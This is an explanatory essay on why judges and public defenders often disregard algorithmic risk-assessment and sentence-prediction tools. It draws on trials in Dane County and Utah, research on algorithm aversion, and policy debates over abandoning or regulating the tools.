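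The Utah judges decided without a hearing. They logged into an online system and read the charges and a short sworn statement, almost always from the arresting officer. They could also search for the person's criminal history. No lawyer argued for or against release, so the judges had far less to consider besides the score than judges in Dane County did, and no lawyer could point the score out to them.

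Judges released 18.3 percent of people without cash bail when they had no score, and 23.6 percent when they had one. With so many cases, a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of it came from people whom the tool recommended releasing without bail. Based on the published percentages, judges released about 28 percent of these people without bail when they received the recommendation, and about 20 percent when they didn't. When the tool recommended something stricter, the release rate hardly changed.

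In Dane County, the tool was usually harsher than the commissioners when they disagreed, but in Utah it was more lenient than the judges. In both places, decisions moved toward the recommendation. Yet Utah judges who saw the score still required cash bail or refused bail for more than 70 percent of the people the tool recommended releasing. A score can change thousands of decisions across a state even while most judges still reject most of its recommendations for leniency.

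Neither trial measures how judges use scores at sentencing, where punishment is also an aim and a plea agreement may already have settled the outcome. Scores could well have a smaller effect there.

### Software that public defenders hardly used

In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) report a field experiment with public defenders, the lawyers the state provides for people who can't afford one. The researchers gave defenders new software that predicted the sentence in a case, and observed non-use directly. The experiment didn't test judges, and the software didn't predict reoffending.

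A defender could use such a prediction to judge a plea offer. If a prosecutor offers 12 months and similar cases usually end in eight, the lawyer has reason to refuse or keep negotiating. In a recruitment email quoted in Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), Abrams suggested that predictions might also help less experienced defenders and reassure clients who doubt that an offer is fair. He was looking for a public defender's office that would let researchers randomize which lawyers got the software first and which of them showed the results to clients. The blog's hostile reply accused him of wanting to use "actual living poor defendants" to validate his tool.

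The defenders who eventually took part had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used the software so little that Abrams and colleagues couldn't estimate its effect on sentences. Low use makes any experiment of this kind much harder because it reduces the average effect. If the software shortens sentences by 10 percent when a lawyer uses it, but lawyers use it in only one case in ten, the average sentence falls by just 1 percent. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many cases.

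The experiment also included a prediction quiz, and the researchers found that the algorithm predicted sentences more accurately than the defenders did. The low use therefore can't be explained by the lawyers being better at prediction than the software. They may still have had good reason not to use it. A lawyer who predicts slightly worse than the algorithm may gain too little from it to justify opening another program between hearings, especially if the prosecutor's offer is plainly good or bad.

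In extensive interviews, defenders gave reasons similar to those judges have given other researchers. They were used to their own way of working and doubted that the software would help enough to justify a change. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had about the case, even where its predictions were still more accurate than their intuition. Judges who used the Public Safety Assessment made much the same complaint, citing weapons or frightened victims.

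Ethical questions about the algorithm's design also reduced trust. A formula that predicts sentences could raise such questions. If judges in a county punish Black defendants more severely, counting race may make the formula more accurate, but a defender may not want to advise a Black client to accept a longer term on that basis. Leaving race out could make the predictions less accurate and would not necessarily remove the bias, because other facts about a case may be correlated with race.

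Like the journalists Christin observed, defenders don't have to decide what punishment someone deserves, yet they still neglected the software. Ordinary habit and doubt about a tool's usefulness may therefore explain much of judges' non-use too. The comparison is limited, though, because the defenders were free to ignore an experimental program, whereas a sentencing judge often receives the risk tool's result as part of the official paperwork.

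The experiment also gives a reason to be cautious about survey answers. The defenders' early enthusiasm was presumably sincere, but it did not reliably predict what they did. The Virginia judges who answered the 2017 survey described an existing habit, which should be easier to report accurately than a future one, but nobody compared their answers with a record of what they opened.

### What software logs can show

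Software can log who opened a risk assessment, when, and for how long, without relying on anyone's memory or wish to look conscientious. Such a log is the most direct measure of whether anyone looked at the assessment. It can also show whether a judge opened the score only after entering the sentence, in which case the score can't have influenced that sentence, even if the judge later cites it.

Combined with a randomized trial, a log would help separate explanations that the Dane County data cannot.

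| How often judges open the score | Effect of providing it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | None found | Most judges did not look |
| Usually | None found | Judges looked, but disagreed or had already reached the same view |
| Usually | Decisions move toward the recommendation | The score persuaded some judges |
| Rarely | Decisions move toward the recommendation | The few who looked responded strongly, or lawyers or staff passed on the result |

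A log can show that someone opened a file, but not whether a judge read the score or gave it any weight. If a clerk opens the file and prints it, the log would miss a judge who studied the paper copy. The log could also wrongly show that the judge opened the file if the clerk used the judge's account.

The research on Pennsylvania's and Virginia's sentencing tools doesn't include logs of whether judges opened the risk results. Such logs would be hard to interpret in those states, because the result appears on a guidelines form that staff and judges open for other reasons. Pennsylvania could put its note on a separate screen and record each visit, but the extra click would probably make judges even less likely to see it. Utah's bail system would suit logging better, since judges there already log in, read the file and enter their decisions online.

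## Why judges set the tools aside, and what follows for policy

Experiments show that a risk score changes some decisions, but not why most judges who disregard a score do so. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, which differ on which judges should be least likely to use a tool and what would make those judges use it more.

| Explanation | Judges least likely to use the tool | What should increase use |
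|---|---|---|
| Distrust of algorithms | Those who have seen the tool make mistakes | Letting judges adjust its forecasts |
| Fear of losing skilled work and being watched | Those whose managers use the tool to monitor them | Keeping the results away from managers |
| Organizational causes | Those whose court gives them little reason or opportunity to use it | A more useful result and better training |
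| Lack of treatment places | Those in counties with few programs | More programs |
| Fear of blame | Those who face re-election or hostile press coverage | Protecting judges from political pressure |

### Distrust after seeing an algorithm err

The best-known research on algorithm aversion comes from outside the courts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people had to bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people, mostly of student age, played business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and estimated how each had ranked among their classmates. The model made estimates from the same facts.

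The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned how accurate each was. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the actual results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result earned a dollar.

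The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment. Their average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students, and 90 to 97 percent larger in ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. In three of the four experiments that compared these groups, the difference was statistically significant even among people who had seen the model outperform the human.

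People seem to forgive human errors more easily than a model's. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its forecasts and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing human forecasts go wrong did not consistently reduce confidence in humans. Participants also greatly overestimated the model's accuracy. In the largest experiment, those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly.

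Judges get more lopsided feedback than these participants did. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone with a low score has committed a new crime, but can't learn that a prisoner with a high score would have stayed out of trouble if released. This could help explain why the effect of Virginia's recommendations faded after the first two years, by which time judges had seen some low-risk people return to court. It doesn't explain much in Pennsylvania, where most of the judges Pruss interviewed had not read the note often enough to see it fail. The note also only recommends getting more information, so it contains no forecast that judges could see turn out wrong.

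The participants in these experiments lost money by rejecting a clearly better forecaster, but judges who reject a risk tool may lose very little. The tools in Virginia and Dane County predicted so poorly that reluctance to use such tools may be good judgment.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding may not extend to judges using advisory tools, because a judge can usually only accept or reject a score, not adjust it. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, which suggests that people may accept a greater chance of very bad forecasts in return for a greater chance of very good ones. Experienced judges who trust themselves to recognize the exceptional defendant may be making a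 similar choice.

### Fear of losing skilled work and being watched

Brayne and Christin attribute resistance among police and legal professionals to fears of deskilling, in which a technology makes a worker's expertise less necessary, and of closer surveillance by managers. They observed workers dragging their feet and obscuring the data that the technology relied on. *Algorithms in practice*, Christin's 2017 comparison of newsrooms and courts, describes two other forms of resistance, gaming the system and open criticism.

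Some of what judges say fits this explanation. Several Pennsylvania judges resented any limit on their discretion, and judges in more than one study recommended risk tools for less experienced colleagues but saw no need to use them themselves. But Pruss points out that Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where managers also used the technology to monitor workers, and she did not find such monitoring in Pennsylvania. The judges she studied generally followed the sentencing guidelines, which also counts against this explanation. Some of them didn't know about the tool, so they couldn't have been resisting it.

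Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible parts of an organization, and the evidence for this claim is stronger. Pruss found unexpected support for it in counties where the pre-sentence report includes a detailed risk assessment, because probation officers there had enormous discretion in preparing the reports. Pretrial officers in Riley's study had similar power because they interpreted, and sometimes changed, the answers used to calculate a score.

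### Pruss's organizational explanation

Pruss attributes non-use in Pennsylvania to three causes that reinforced each other, none of which concerns the formula's accuracy or bias. Judges in each county already had settled habits about when to order a pre-sentence report. Under pressure, the Commission then weakened the tool until it could influence only whether a judge ordered a report, and judges did not want to change that practice. Poor communication also left many judges unaware of the note or confused about it.

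Of the five explanations, only this one easily accounts for the judges who strongly supported risk tools but ignored this tool. These judges had no use for the note. They didn't distrust algorithms or fear being replaced, and ordering a report required no treatment place and little political courage.

It also explains fairly well why some judges disliked the score but wanted more data. These judges asked which sentences reduce reoffending, which they probably wouldn't have done if they distrusted statistics in general. The Commission's tool satisfied the legislature's mandate and calmed some of the public opposition, but it didn't give them that information.

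The organizational explanation is less useful outside Pennsylvania. Virginia's tool gives a direct recommendation on the sentence, so neither habits about reports nor a weakened design can explain why judges decline to follow it. Poor communication can explain why some Virginia judges didn't know the tool's purpose, but not why well-informed judges overrule it. "Organizational causes" could also include workload, funding and elections. Researchers need to say in advance which of these causes matter in a particular court, because otherwise no finding could count against the explanation.

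### Treatment places

*Assessing Risk* reports that Virginia judges' use of alternatives without jail was 44 percent in the areas with the fewest treatment resources and 71 percent in those with the most. These are probably percentages of the people who received an alternative, since only 22 percent of all low-risk defendants got one without jail. If so, the availability of treatment may affect which alternative a judge chooses more than whether the judge follows the tool.

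A shortage of programs also can't explain why judges refuse to release people before trial on only a promise to return, because that kind of release doesn't require a place in a treatment program.

### Elections and blame

Twenty-nine states elect their trial judges, according to Stevenson and Doleac's policy brief. Kentucky is one of them. The brief cites research showing that judges impose harsher sentences as re-election approaches, which fits Esthappan's point that judges risk blame mainly for releasing people.

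Esthappan also cites more direct evidence from a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. Judges were more likely to be harsher than the risk scores suggested after events such as an arrest for a violent crime of someone a local court had released. That person had no connection to the cases before the judges, so the change probably came from alarm or fear of blame rather than new information about the defendants.

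The type of charge can also lead judges to set a tool aside. In 2016, a journalist reviewed more than 1,500 cases in Chicago and found that judges went against the risk tool 85 percent of the time. They set bail for 98 percent of people charged with gun possession, although the tool recommended it in only about 5 percent of those cases. Judges may have feared blame for a later shooting or believed that the tool underestimated the danger.

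Fear of blame can't explain departures toward leniency. Virginia's judges gave alternative sentences to many people the tool classed as higher-risk, and they often treated young defendants more leniently than their risk scores suggested. A judge who mainly wanted to avoid criticism would have followed the tool in those cases.

The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a web summary of Stevenson and Doleac's brief, concludes that nobody will truly fix the criminal justice system without taking politics out of how judges get and keep their jobs. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. The brief analyzes only two states, and in both, judges depend on voters or legislators for their jobs. Release rates also varied widely among Kentucky judges, even though they are all chosen in the same way.

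### Disagreement about what a sentence is for

None of the five explanations accounts for Virginia judges' leniency toward the young. The most likely reason is that these judges didn't think a high risk of reoffending should disqualify young people from alternatives to incarceration. When the National Center for State Courts evaluated an early version of Virginia's tool, judges and probation officers complained that young men had difficulty qualifying for these alternatives. An unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and one more point ruled him out. They knew that such men often reoffended, but they thought this group needed services most.

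These judges and officers accepted the forecast but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Some Pennsylvania judges who asked how different sentences affect reoffending may have done the same.

If this explanation is right, some judges in a county with plenty of treatment places would still depart from even a perfectly accurate tool. The explanation should matter less before trial, but judges often disregard scores then too, so it can't be the only one.

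### The case for abandoning the tools

Pruss argues that states should abandon recidivism risk tools because they consume scarce resources and have not been shown to do any good. Her argument does not depend on the tools being biased or inaccurate. She adds that an ineffective tool can do political harm by giving the impression that a state has acted against mass incarceration. She would rather see states abolish cash bail, release elderly prisoners, and invest in schools and communities. She says these measures don't depend on each judge sharing the policy's goals.

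That last point is strong, given how widely judges vary in their use of the tools. The cost argument is harder to assess because Pruss doesn't estimate the cost of Pennsylvania's tool or of the alternatives. The state has already paid for ten years of development, and the software now adds the note automatically. Her argument therefore applies more to a state considering a new tool than to one deciding whether to keep an existing tool, although an existing tool still costs money for training and revalidation.

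The claim that the tools change little is true of Pennsylvania's note but not of every tool. Virginia's tool appears to have lengthened some sentences and shortened others. In the Utah trial, published after Pruss's study, giving judges a score increased releases without cash bail. A state that abandoned a tool like Utah's would probably have fewer such releases unless it replaced the tool.

### The case for changing how courts use them

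Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, two of the researchers behind the Virginia survey, want to keep risk tools but regulate them more closely. In *Assessing Risk*, they argue that before courts use a tool, scientists should check its validity and it should be approved through a public process. They add that judges must understand and value the tool, and have somewhere to send low-risk people. They propose changes to training, presentation, the structure of decisions and monitoring.

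Training is probably the easiest of these to justify, since some judges in Pennsylvania and Virginia didn't know what their tool was for. But it is unlikely to persuade a judge who understands the tool and disagrees with it.

People may respond differently to "20 out of 100 people", "20 percent" and "high risk", even when all three describe the same forecast. Judges tend to prefer categories, which don't show where the cutoffs were set. Garrett and Monahan suggest that a recommendation of no jail or prison might influence a judge more than a label such as "low risk". There is little evidence on which format works best in criminal cases, and the Pennsylvania judges wanted incompatible things. The modest effect of the Dane County printout gives a rough idea of how much clear presentation can achieve.

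To structure judges' decisions, Garrett and Monahan consider making the recommendation for low-risk people the default. A judge who rejected it would have to give a convincing reason, which the state's sentencing commission could review. In Virginia, the judge could choose a reason from a menu on the electronic form, such as the lack of a suitable local program or a belief that the score understates the risk. Choosing one would take a few seconds, which addresses the judges' complaint about paperwork.

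Kentucky's experience is discouraging, because the state had a default and required written reasons, yet releases still fell back after each reform. A menu of reasons would make it even easier to give a perfunctory one, but a commission could use it to count how many refusals judges attributed to missing programs and how many to disagreement with the score.

Monitoring could show which judges or counties rarely follow the tool. But if Brayne and Christin are right that professionals resist algorithms partly because they fear surveillance, reports on individual judges could make them resist more. Garrett and Monahan themselves warn that such feedback could unfairly penalize judges in counties with few treatment programs.

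Higher courts could also review these decisions. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that bail judges had departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, and ruled that the county's cash bail system violated due process. An appeals court largely upheld the ruling, but thought that requiring judges to explain each refusal in writing would be too burdensome. Garrett and Monahan favor stronger safeguards, because a judge can give an individual reason in every case and still impose cash bail automatically.

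### What New Jersey's bail reform can show

New Jersey is the best-known apparent success for a risk tool. The state's courts report that the number of people in jail awaiting trial fell from almost 9,000 in 2016 to about 5,000 at the end of 2018. They describe this as a 55 percent decline, although the rounded figures give about 44 percent. Both figures are far larger than the change in Kentucky or Virginia.

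New Jersey adopted the Public Safety Assessment as part of a broader reform that largely replaced money bail and provided monitoring and other services for most released defendants. Garrett and Monahan suggest that the tool worked better there partly because judges receive a framework for turning scores into decisions. Stevenson and Doleac point out that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges and that two successive governors championed criminal justice reform. All of these factors could have contributed, but the statewide totals don't separate their effects.

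The randomized trials in Dane County and Utah suggest that the score alone accounts for only a small part of the fall. But neither trial tested a score combined with legal rules as broad as New Jersey's, and the score and the rules together may have had more effect than either would have had alone.

New Jersey's experience therefore doesn't settle the dispute. Pruss could argue that restricting money bail, one of her preferred reforms, produced most of the results and that the tool was an unnecessary expense. Garrett and Monahan could reply that the tool helped judges decide whom to release once they no longer routinely set money bail. Evidence from Maryland offers some support for that reply. After the state's highest court adopted rules meant to end the use of cash bail, one study found that cash bail fell by 11 percent in Prince George's County but detention without bond rose by almost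 15 percent.

Even a clear answer about New Jersey would reveal little about sentencing, where judges can't rely on the presumption of innocence as a reason for leniency.

### Whether non-use does harm

Whether judges should use a tool more depends partly on who would gain and who would lose. In Virginia, some low-risk people probably spent months in jail or prison that they could have avoided if judges had followed the tool's recommendation of an alternative sentence.

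Simulations also suggest that if judges in Virginia had fully followed the risk tool, the gap between young and older people's sentences would have been wider. This could happen without harsher sentences for young people. If a court diverts more low-risk people and leaves everyone else's sentence alone, older people benefit more. That may still be unfair, but it is a different kind of harm from adding prison time because of someone's youth.

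Virginia's tool was supposed to identify low-risk people for leniency, but judges or prosecutors apparently treated it as a bad sign when the tool didn't recommend leniency. The Model Penal Code's plan to use tools mainly to identify low-risk people would face the same problem, unless courts could stop judges from drawing that inference.

Pennsylvania judges did little harm by not using the tool, and they may have spared low-risk defendants a wait in jail for a report. Some of the tool's opponents had wanted it to be weak. Hannah Sassaman, a Philadelphia organizer, said the day after the tool was adopted that the final version would be "considerably less damaging" than the earlier one.

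Inconsistent use could be worse than either full use or none. If judges follow recommendations for leniency less often for Black defendants, as research on Kentucky found, a tool can widen racial gaps even if its scores are fair. But always following the tool would also create arbitrary differences, since a single point on Virginia's scale could decide whether someone went to prison.
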